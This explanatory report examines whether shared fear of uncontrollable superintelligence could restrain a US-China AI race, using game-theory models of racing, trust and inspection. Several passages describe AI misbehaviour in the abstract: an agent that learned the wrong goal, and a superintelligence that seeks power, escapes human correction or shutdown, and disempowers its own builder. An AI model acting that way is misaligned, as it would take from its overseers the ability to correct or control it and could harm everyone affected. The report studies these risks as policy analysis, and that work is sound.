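# Does shared fear of uncontrollable AI restrain the race between the United States and China?

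## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American politicians and executives often say the two countries are in a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI with general, human-level abilities. President Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is less clear whether China is running the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little in Chinese leaders' public words or conduct to suggest that they are trying to reach superintelligence first.

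Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers hold that a race to build one has no winner, because the system would obey nobody. A leader who expects this would want both countries to stop, since a six-month lead would only make the disaster start six months sooner and in his own country. His remaining worry would be whether the rival agrees. A leader in the same position who expects the first superintelligence to obey its builder would believe that finishing first brings lasting dominance and finishing second brings subjection. She would give up almost anything for a six-month lead, and would see a rival's offer to stop as a chance to get ahead.

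In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the premises used to justify racing also imply that racing is dangerous. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would overpower the armed forces of a great power, including its nuclear weapons. A system that could do this to a rival could also do it to its builder, if the builder lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that loss is, but they argue that the advocates' own premise implies higher odds. A system can surpass every army and every competing AI only if capabilities jump very fast, which leaves engineers little time to develop methods of control. The claim about how severe a loss of control would be follows almost directly from the advocates' premise, but the claim about its likelihood is a conjecture about how the technology will develop, and a leader could accept the first while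 dismissing the second.

### The main terms

No superintelligence exists yet. The definition above is close to the one that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of the literature on the race uses a lower bar, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". The White House named its new talks with Beijing the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while China calls them an AI dialogue. Trump and his officials now use the word for AI in general, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always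 Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An American official who speaks of superintelligence may therefore mean ordinary software.

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its builders did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot, which during training looked exactly like learning to collect the coin. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly that a superintelligence would harm people without malice, as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for instance by consuming resources that people need.

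Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system. A misaligned system that its engineers can still switch off is a faulty product they can repair. Published definitions differ in breadth. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows the Safety Report's narrower wording, under which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The narrower sense is the relevant one for the race, because a government can tolerate an unpredictable chatbot.

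The Chinese word, *shikong*, is even looser. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It proposes one close to the English sense, in which either the system fails to follow the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. But under the same heading it also lists the danger that terrorists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even though the system would then be obeying its user.

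In a winner-take-all race, the competitors believe that whoever finishes first will gain lasting dominance over the other. They may be wrong. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would bring such dominance only if it arrived in a sudden leap and could undermine a nuclear deterrent. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to doubt that even an early superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal before the rival intervened.

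Shared fear here means that the leaders of the United States and China both believe an uncontrolled superintelligence would defeat the country that built it as well as its rival.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the race. In both, each government either races or holds back. The tables rank the four possible outcomes for one government, and the rival's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

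In the prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | second best | worst |
| We race | best | third best |

Each column shows that a government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing wins the prize if the rival holds back and avoids subjection if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and end up with their third choice. A treaty changes little, because each side gains by breaking it even when it expects the other to comply. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the RAND Corporation, starts from this game between the United States and China. In its model, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the two governments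 settle on sabotaging each other.

In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | best | worst |
| We race | second best | third best |

Only the left-hand column has changed. Racing alone was the best outcome when it led to a prize, but it ranks below mutual restraint once leaders think it will probably lead to a machine that nobody controls. The right-hand column stays the same because the rival might still control its own machine, which would leave the side that held back at the rival's mercy. This kind of fear makes mutual restraint stable, but a mutual race remains stable too. Leaders who were *certain* that nobody could control a superintelligence would be playing a third game. Every outcome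 in which somebody built one would be equally ruinous, so a country would lose nothing by holding back, whatever its rival did. Rendall and colleagues consider the danger grave but stop well short of that certainty.

Some writers deny that the left-hand column changes. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the risk of extinction falls on everyone while supremacy goes only to the winner, so a rational government ignores the risk and races. This argument is persuasive when the rival is racing, since the danger then exists whatever one's own side does, but it is much weaker when the rival holds back, because the danger then exists only if one's own side creates it.

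A government's required trust is the lowest probability of its rival holding back that makes holding back its own best choice. Calculating it takes numerical payoffs, not just a ranking of outcomes. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back alone, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. The order here follows their definition of the game.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. The worse a government thinks a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the lower its required trust.

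The same paper describes a case in which a government fears losing control of superintelligence but builds it anyway. American leaders are close to building it and put the chance of a fatal loss of control at 10 per cent. They also see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not, and they consider Chinese dominance no better than human extinction. They build because 10 per cent is the lower risk. They would hold back if inspections brought their estimate of the chance that China would build it below 10 per cent. They would also hold back on the original figures if they thought extinction three times as bad as Chinese dominance and gave Chinese engineers the same 90 per cent chance of keeping control.

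### The links in the claim

For shared fear to restrain the race in practice, several things have to be true together:

1. Leaders think that superintelligence is possible.
2. They think that it may escape control.
3. They think that its builder would then lose too.
4. Each leadership believes that the other thinks so.
5. Each can tell whether the other is holding back.

The first three are first-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about AI itself. The fourth is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what the other side believes. The difference matters because the leaders of both countries could be privately terrified of superintelligence while supposing that the other side sees only a prize. Each side would then expect the other to race, and so both would race. In Roussel and colleagues' numerical model, the cost of losing control can exceed the value of winning, but that cost is an objective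 quantity that is the same for both players. They leave to future work the possibility that the players hold different beliefs about the cost, and the question of what each knows about the other's beliefs.

If the first item on the list fails because leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, they will neither fear it nor race to build it. They may still push ordinary AI forward for money or military use and end up with more capable systems than they expected. The greater danger is a leadership that believes in superintelligence and has no doubt that its own engineers will control it.

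Writers disagree about how well each side must be able to see what the other is doing. Delaney expects that without confidence in the rival's compliance, each side will feel pressure to defect first. Katzke and Futerman require less confidence. In AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, they write that the worse the consequences of racing, the more imperfection in verification governments can tolerate. They also expect the huge data centres that such a project needs to be hard to hide, though they concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to manage with far fewer chips. They further suggest that two governments which know each other to be rational need little inspection, but this assumes the second-order belief, because a rational rival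 that expects to control the AI would race.

### Four other fears in similar words

A leader can hold any of four neighbouring fears without holding the shared fear, and most of them do little to slow a race.

The fear that the rival will win speeds up the race. This fear of losing assumes that the AI will obey its builder. The fear of uncontrollable AI can still look the same to an outside observer because, as Delaney notes, an American superintelligence could disempower China whether it escaped or obeyed. Either prospect gives Beijing a reason to stop the American project, but only the prospect of escape gives it a reason to stop its own.

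Fear of AI-enabled cyberattack or terrorism is fear that people will misuse a system that does what they ask. Governments can respond by guarding their models, restricting access and warning each other of incidents, while continuing to race.

The fear that machines will launch nuclear weapons is about what commanders hand over to software. Rendall and colleagues class it as a danger of war, separate from loss of control, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Software far below superintelligence could misread a crisis and start such a war. The usual remedy, requiring a human to approve the launch, does not limit what laboratories may build. Washington and Beijing endorsed that remedy in 2024, and talk of "human control" has since blurred the distinction between nuclear launch and loss of control. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American Treasury Secretary,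 Scott Bessent, described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff, reported that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", with no mention of the military. The Chinese wording could apply equally to superintelligence or a targeting program.

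Leaders may also fear what AI will do to their own government. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who control an obedient superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup far easier. Rulers of a one-party state may worry as much about AI that spreads forbidden opinions. Such fears could lead leaders to hold a project back, or just to supervise it more closely.

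### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models assume the belief and derive what leaders who held it would do, so they cannot show that anyone holds it. Evidence for that has to come from statements, agreements, surveys and conduct, all of which have weaknesses. Leaders choose their words for an audience. An agreement may rest on a different fear from the one its wording suggests. Surveys mostly reach scientists and the public, who do not set policy. Roussel and colleagues read open letters, American opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that states increasingly see losing control as costly, but these are weak evidence of what Washington believes and weaker evidence of what Beijing believes.

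Conduct is strongest as evidence of a government's beliefs when it is a costly signal, an act that the government would be unlikely to take unless it held the belief the act suggests. One example would be halting its own most advanced AI project while still ahead. Most conduct is harder to interpret. If Chinese leaders are indeed not racing to superintelligence, they may fear it, but they may also doubt that today's language models will ever become superintelligent. Delaney finds this doubt more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

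## Models in which shared fear makes restraint stable

Several researchers have modeled what two rational governments would do if both feared losing control of the AI they were building. In most of these models, enough fear turns the race into a trust dilemma. The models differ widely on how much fear is enough and on how confident each government must be that the other will show restraint.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

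Katzke and Futerman adopt two premises from advocates of racing without arguing for either. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, wrote in 2024 that its owners would "wield complete dominance" over everyone else. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. Advocates need this premise too, because a government unaware of the military advantage would not race to gain it.

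The first premise is that losing control of a superintelligence would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rival. Nuclear weapons need people to launch them, but a superintelligence strong enough to defeat a great power would probably pursue goals by itself. If those goals differed from what its engineers intended, it might seek power, since power is useful for almost any goal. The second premise is that a government that cares most about survival should fear being overthrown by its own machine as much as being conquered by its rival.

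It is less obvious that racing makes the danger worse. Many advocates of racing argue that researchers learn to control AI by studying the most advanced systems, so slower development would slow safety research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that this may be partly true, but point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that tell a developer when to stop, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to do so.

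Katzke and Futerman base their case for a trust dilemma on the dangers of war and concentrated power at home, as well as loss of control. They expect a race to invite war because a nuclear power that is about to lose its deterrent might attack the other side's data centres first. An American project could avoid this, they argue, only if China failed to grasp the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. If China failed to grasp the stakes, America would have no reason to race. They think a project of this size is unlikely to stay secret, and if China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. The payoffs they assign reflect all three dangers, so a government could find itself in their trust dilemma because it feared war, even if it did not worry much about losing control.

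Under those payoffs, a government that holds back instead of racing loses 1 if its rival races and gains 8 if its rival also holds back. In general, the required trust is the possible loss divided by the sum of that loss and the possible gain. Here it is one in nine, or about 11 per cent.

The same formula explains the paper's other example, in which American leaders build superintelligence at a 10 per cent risk of losing control, although they are 80 per cent sure that China will hold back. If survival as an independent country is worth 1, and extinction and Chinese dominance are both worth 0, then building is worth 0.9, mutual restraint is worth 1, and holding back while China builds is worth 0. Compared with building, holding back gains 0.1 if China also holds back and loses 0.9 if it doesn't, so American leaders would need to be at least 90 per cent sure of China's restraint to hold back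 themselves.

Katzke and Futerman chose their payoffs to illustrate an ordering, so neither 11 nor 90 per cent describes the real United States. But the gap between them shows how much fear the optimistic figure requires. Let *q* be the chance that a builder loses control, which leaders think is the same in both countries, and let extinction count as *k* times as bad as domination by the rival. Required trust in the example is then (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *kq*). This formula and the values below follow from the paper's assumptions but do not appear in it.

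| Chance of losing control | Extinction compared with domination | Required trust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | equally bad | 90% |
| 10% | 3 times as bad | 75% |
| 10% | 10 times as bad | 47% |
| 10% | 72 times as bad | 11% |
| 50% | equally bad | 50% |
| 50% | 3 times as bad | 25% |
| 89% | equally bad | 11% |

A government that cares only about its own survival has little reason to treat extinction as worse than conquest, because it ceases to exist as an independent power either way. But the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Leaders who shared his values would hold back on fairly slight evidence that the rival was doing the same, while others would do so only if they thought the danger was very high or trusted the rival a great deal.

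### Where the prisoner's dilemma ends

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), gives an exact condition for the change from one game to the other. In its model, two identical countries each choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

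| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep to baseline | ½*A* + ½*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| We accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | ½*A* + ½*B* − *c* |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*. This adds (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to its expected payoff, while accelerating subtracts *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, but mutual restraint becomes stable if *c* is larger.

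Abraham and colleagues' formula sets a lower threshold than their summary, which says that the perceived costs must be higher than the first-mover advantage. Because ½ − *x* is always less than one half, *c* never needs to exceed half the gap between first and second place, even when acceleration makes victory almost certain. If a lone accelerator wins three times in four, a quarter of the gap is enough. However, *c* is an expected harm, not the harm of the catastrophe itself. If acceleration brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe must be two and a half times as bad as coming second instead of first for *c* to equal a quarter of the gap.

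The RAND report does not calculate the required trust in this model, but it equals the gain from accelerating alone divided by *c*. When *c* is only slightly larger than the gain, each country must be nearly certain that the other will hold back. The required trust falls to 50 per cent when *c* is twice the gain, and to 10 per cent when it is ten times the gain.

However large *c* becomes, required trust never falls to zero, because the model assumes that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. Once one country has accelerated, both face *c* whether or not the other follows, so only the prize affects the other's choice. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add risk. If the added harm exceeded (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), each country would do better to hold back even against a rival that was racing. David Tan takes the opposing view in *Strategic Preemption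 Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision at all.

The cost *c* also combines the fear of losing control of AI with fears of its misuse to make new weapons and of war between great powers. The formula works the same way for a government that worries only about terrorists. But it requires both governments to see the same cost, because Abraham and colleagues assume that the two assess the risks and rewards identically.

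In the second version of the model, the race lasts many rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they already have. If AGI is unlikely to arrive for a long time, these returns can sustain restraint even where the single-round game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If the two countries fix their pace in advance, restraint requires steady development to bring higher returns in the meantime than accelerating alone. If they can instead respond to a breach by accelerating permanently, they will keep to steady development as long as AGI is far enough off and both earn more from mutual restraint than from a mutual race.

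Steady development seems unlikely to earn more per year than racing, since faster progress usually brings products to market sooner. If it earns less, the ordinary returns add to the temptation to race. As AGI gets closer, these returns matter less, so restraint depends increasingly on *c*. Root, whose basic game ends in mutual sabotage, likewise finds that existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

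### When one country is ahead

Roussel and colleagues allow for differences between the United States and China in their model, published as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They describe each country's position with a few variables. Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the follower. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. Each country also has a safety level, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

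A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*. Catastrophe costs both countries *C*, whichever of them causes it. If a country's own safety level is *s* and its rival's is *r*, its expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the harm from a catastrophe could not exceed the benefit of winning. In the newer model, *C* can exceed 1, and most of the new results come from that change.

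When both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half if they are equal. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Let *L* be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues then derive two thresholds for each country, four in all:

- It pauses if its rival pauses when *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*L* / (1 − *s*) − 1.
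- It pauses even if its rival races when *C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*L* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

In both formulas, *s* is the safety level of a country that races. The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both find it rational to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

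Roussel and colleagues draw these worlds as regions on charts but do not work through a numerical case. Putting numbers into their formulas shows how large the fear has to be. Suppose two equal countries are in a winner-take-all race, with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *s* = 0.85. If one races and the other does not, its odds of winning rise from even to about 4.5 to 1, an 82 per cent chance.

| Cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) | What each country does | Required trust |
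|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | races whatever the rival does | no amount is enough |
| 2 | matches its rival | 79% |
| 3 | matches its rival | 48% |
| 4 | matches its rival | 31% |
| 5 | matches its rival | 20% |
| 8 | matches its rival | 3% |
| Above about 8.9 | pauses whatever the rival does | none needed |

With *W* at 1, a *C* of 2 means that the gap between catastrophe and defeat is twice the gap between defeat and victory. A government with these values is already in a trust dilemma, but it will pause only if it is nearly 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. The required trust falls quickly as fear grows. When *C* is above 8.9, the government will not race even if its rival does, because joining the race makes catastrophe slightly more likely, and that outweighs the better chance of victory.

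These thresholds also depend heavily on how likely leaders think catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about the extra risk that comes from racing. If leaders think racing gives the same speed advantage at only a 5 per cent risk, *C* must reach about 6.8 before a mutual pause becomes stable, compared with 1.6 at 15 per cent. At 30 per cent, about 0.3 is enough. The model cannot produce these comparisons directly because a single number, *s*, sets both the risk a racing country takes and the speed it gains.

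Greater uncertainty about the technology encourages restraint because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling this uncertainty, σ, from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A gap between the countries has a larger effect. If Δ is 0.2 and the other values are unchanged, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice.

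| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal countries | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Leader | at any *C* | *C* above 1.35 |
| Follower | *C* above 3.6 | *C* above 16.4 |

The leader needs little fear to pause. Racing against a paused follower would raise its chance of winning from 88 to 97 per cent, but it would lose control in 15 per cent of those victories. The follower has much more to gain, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, so it needs more than twice as much fear as a country in an equal contest before it will join a pause. When *C* is between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower tries to race past it. Above 3.6 both countries pause, and trust no longer matters because the follower knows that the leader will pause in any case. If China is behind, Beijing's fear of losing control therefore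 matters more than Washington's.

That conclusion depends on an odd feature of the model. When both countries "pause", one still wins by building superintelligence safely, and it will probably be the country in front. This is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium, and it explains why the leader is so willing to pause. Suppose instead that a mutual pause left both countries where they are today, and that each valued this at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. The follower would then keep the pause at any *C*, since racing alone is worth at most 0.32 to it, but the leader would keep it only if *C* were above about 2.2. A real halt would therefore require more fear from the leader than from the follower, which is the reverse of the published result.

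The model also assumes that pausing removes the danger completely. Leaders who believed that nobody would ever learn to control a superintelligence would not expect a pause of any length to make victory safe.

### Whether there is a prize

The models so far assume that the winner gains something worth racing for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring lasting dominance. They write that a country whose AI is far ahead might well gain control over its rival, but that a lead of one step might not be enough. Military strength may depend more on how many drones and other weapons a country can manufacture than on software quality, and robotics has advanced slowly.

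Large leads are also hard to keep. Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, or they can steal the model itself. In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed leading AI companies at level two or three on a cybersecurity scale where level five, the highest, means protection against determined attacks by well-resourced states. A country falling behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

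One objection is that AI systems that improve AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and that a government that lost control of its AI could not use its lead. They say none of these arguments is conclusive.

They express the effect on the race in a series of tables, summarised here with the required trust that each implies:

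| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | certainty |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The authors warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, so the 33 per cent is only an illustration. In the second row, fear of catastrophe makes a mutual race worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a trust dilemma only in the last row, after the authors reduce the value of the prize and add the benefits of cooperation.

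Fear has so little effect here because the danger lowers the payoffs only when both countries race. A country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, although it has less reason to hurry. If the payoff for racing alone were reduced by one point for this danger and another because the prize is doubtful, it would fall to 2. The game would then be a trust dilemma with a required trust of 50 per cent, even before any benefit from cooperation was added.

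In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, doubt about the prize lowers the two thresholds for equal countries. Reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 takes them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Dung is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent. Two of the later paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence.

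Doubting that superintelligence would bring the prize of military superiority can also weaken the argument from shared fear. Katzke and Futerman inferred that an uncontrolled superintelligence would defeat its builder because it could defeat any army. If it could not overpower China, it might not be able to overpower the United States either, and Washington would have less to fear as well as less to win. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as separate quantities but mention that they may be linked. If both shrink in proportion, the trust that restraint requires in their model stays the same. Doubting the prize makes restraint easier only for leaders who think AI could escape control and ruin a country by some route other than sudden military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one such route, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems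 that they can no longer take them back.

### Trust and inspection

Whether a government reaches the threshold of required trust depends on what it can learn about its rival and on its own behavior. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race, because the rival concludes that it has no choice. The calculations above omit this effect because they treat the rival's probability of holding back as fixed. This effect weakens the case for racing as a precaution, at least when the rival has not yet decided whether to race.

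Katzke and Futerman consider two ways of raising trust, public promises and inspection. A public promise gives a government more to lose by cheating, but they doubt that any promise between governments could matter much when survival is at stake. Inspection shows each side what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work they discuss, found that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance often see enough to threaten the inspected country's security.

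Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an exception, because they think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from most civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason for caution about inspection. In Gan's model, a laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger systems and do safety research. Inspectors who counted the chips would still have to find out what the laboratory was using them for.

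Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is also less optimistic about incentives. In Gan's main example, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, including loss of control. Both countries gain from a pause, but each would gain more by secretly continuing development. Cooperation therefore requires monitoring good enough to deter cheating, and lasts only while the monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

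Monitoring becomes more expensive during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years it would need less than six months, which leaves the leader much less time to discover the breach and respond. In this example, voluntary cooperation is worthwhile for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost means cooperation is never worthwhile. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the numbers as an illustration. They still show that a country may be tempted to cheat even when its estimate of the danger is very high.

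None of these models covers the case in which each government is unsure how much the other fears losing control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes private information, but the uncertainty is about whether a country that wins would use its advantage against the loser, not about the harm from losing control.

The formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive show how this kind of uncertainty could lead both governments to race even when both are frightened enough to stop. Suppose that Washington and Beijing are equally capable and that each privately puts *C* at 5. Each would pause if it saw at least a 20 per cent chance that the other would do so. But if each believes that the other puts *C* at 1, it expects the other to race whatever happens, so its trust is zero and it races too. A government that didn't know what the other believed would pause only if it privately put *C* above 8.9.

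## Models in which shared fear leaves the race running

In the models above, two frightened governments race only if they trust each other too little. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, directly challenges the claim that shared fear restrains a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026), he argues that the size of the danger stops mattering once a race is under way. Tan uses the term "AGI" for AI at the level of superintelligence.

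### How the fear of ruin cancels out

Tan imagines two countries that are both close to deploying such a system. Whichever deploys first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. *V* is the value of the technology, *I* is the cost of deploying it, and π is the chance that it does what its builder intended. If it does not, each country suffers a loss of *D*. *S* is the follower's share of the value if all goes well, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

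leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a country cannot escape an uncontrolled superintelligence by having let someone else build it. A government choosing between leading and following compares the two lines, and the ruin term drops out. Leading is better whenever *V* is above the preemption threshold:

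*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

*D* does not appear in this formula, so a government would make the same choice whether it expected to lose a city or everything. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. *D* does appear in the survival threshold, above which deploying has a positive expected value:

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a country expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys first. A larger *D* raises the survival threshold and leaves the preemption threshold alone, so the region grows with the danger. (Tan's proof subtracts the survival threshold from the preemption threshold, which would make the region shrink. The result holds if the subtraction goes the other way.)

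These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Tan's paper. Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 5, π is 0.8, *D* is 1,000 and *S* is zero. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 5 = −125, and the follower's is −200. The thresholds are 6.25 and 256.25, so a value of 100 is well inside the suicide region. If *D* were 10,000, the expected payoffs would be −1,925 for the leader and −2,000 for the follower. Both would be far worse off, but leading would still be better than following by 75.

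Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. The attacker's expected payoff is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and a country that waits gets zero because the peace holds. Attacking is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π. This threshold rises with *D*, so greater fear of nuclear war makes a first strike less attractive.

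When *S* is zero, however, that formula is identical to the survival threshold for AI. The two cases differ only in what happens to a country that waits. Tan assumes that a nuclear enemy does not strike it but that an AI rival deploys. He reasons that the threat of retaliation restrains a nuclear enemy, whereas a country that has lost the race to superintelligence cannot retaliate.

### Whether the rival will deploy anyway

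If neither country deploys, neither wins the prize or suffers the ruin, and both get zero. The game is again a trust dilemma. In the example, a government that expects its rival to hold back does the same, because holding back yields zero and deploying yields −125. A government that expects its rival to deploy tries to go first, because that yields −125 and holding back yields −200.

A side that deploys first loses 125 whatever its rival had planned. One that holds back loses 200 if the rival then deploys and nothing if it doesn't, so the required trust is 37.5 per cent. Inside the suicide region, with *S* at zero, the general formula for required trust is (π*V* − *I*) / ((1 − π)*D*), which is the gain from leading instead of following, divided by the expected loss from ruin. *D* cancels out of the gain, so it appears only in the denominator.

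| Cost of ruin (*D*) | Leader expects | Follower expects | Gain from leading | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | −60 | 75 | no amount is enough |
| 500 | −25 | −100 | 75 | 75% |
| 1,000 | −125 | −200 | 75 | 38% |
| 10,000 | −1,925 | −2,000 | 75 | 4% |

Greater fear therefore makes no difference to a government that is certain its rival is about to deploy, but it makes a large difference to one that is unsure.

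Tan's formula also understates his case in one respect. He describes defeat as the loss of sovereignty, but when *S* is zero, the follower loses nothing from an obedient foreign superintelligence. If defeat meant a loss of 500, the follower in the example would expect −600 and the required trust would rise to 79 per cent. Fear of ruin would still reduce the required trust, to about 20 per cent at a *D* of 10,000.

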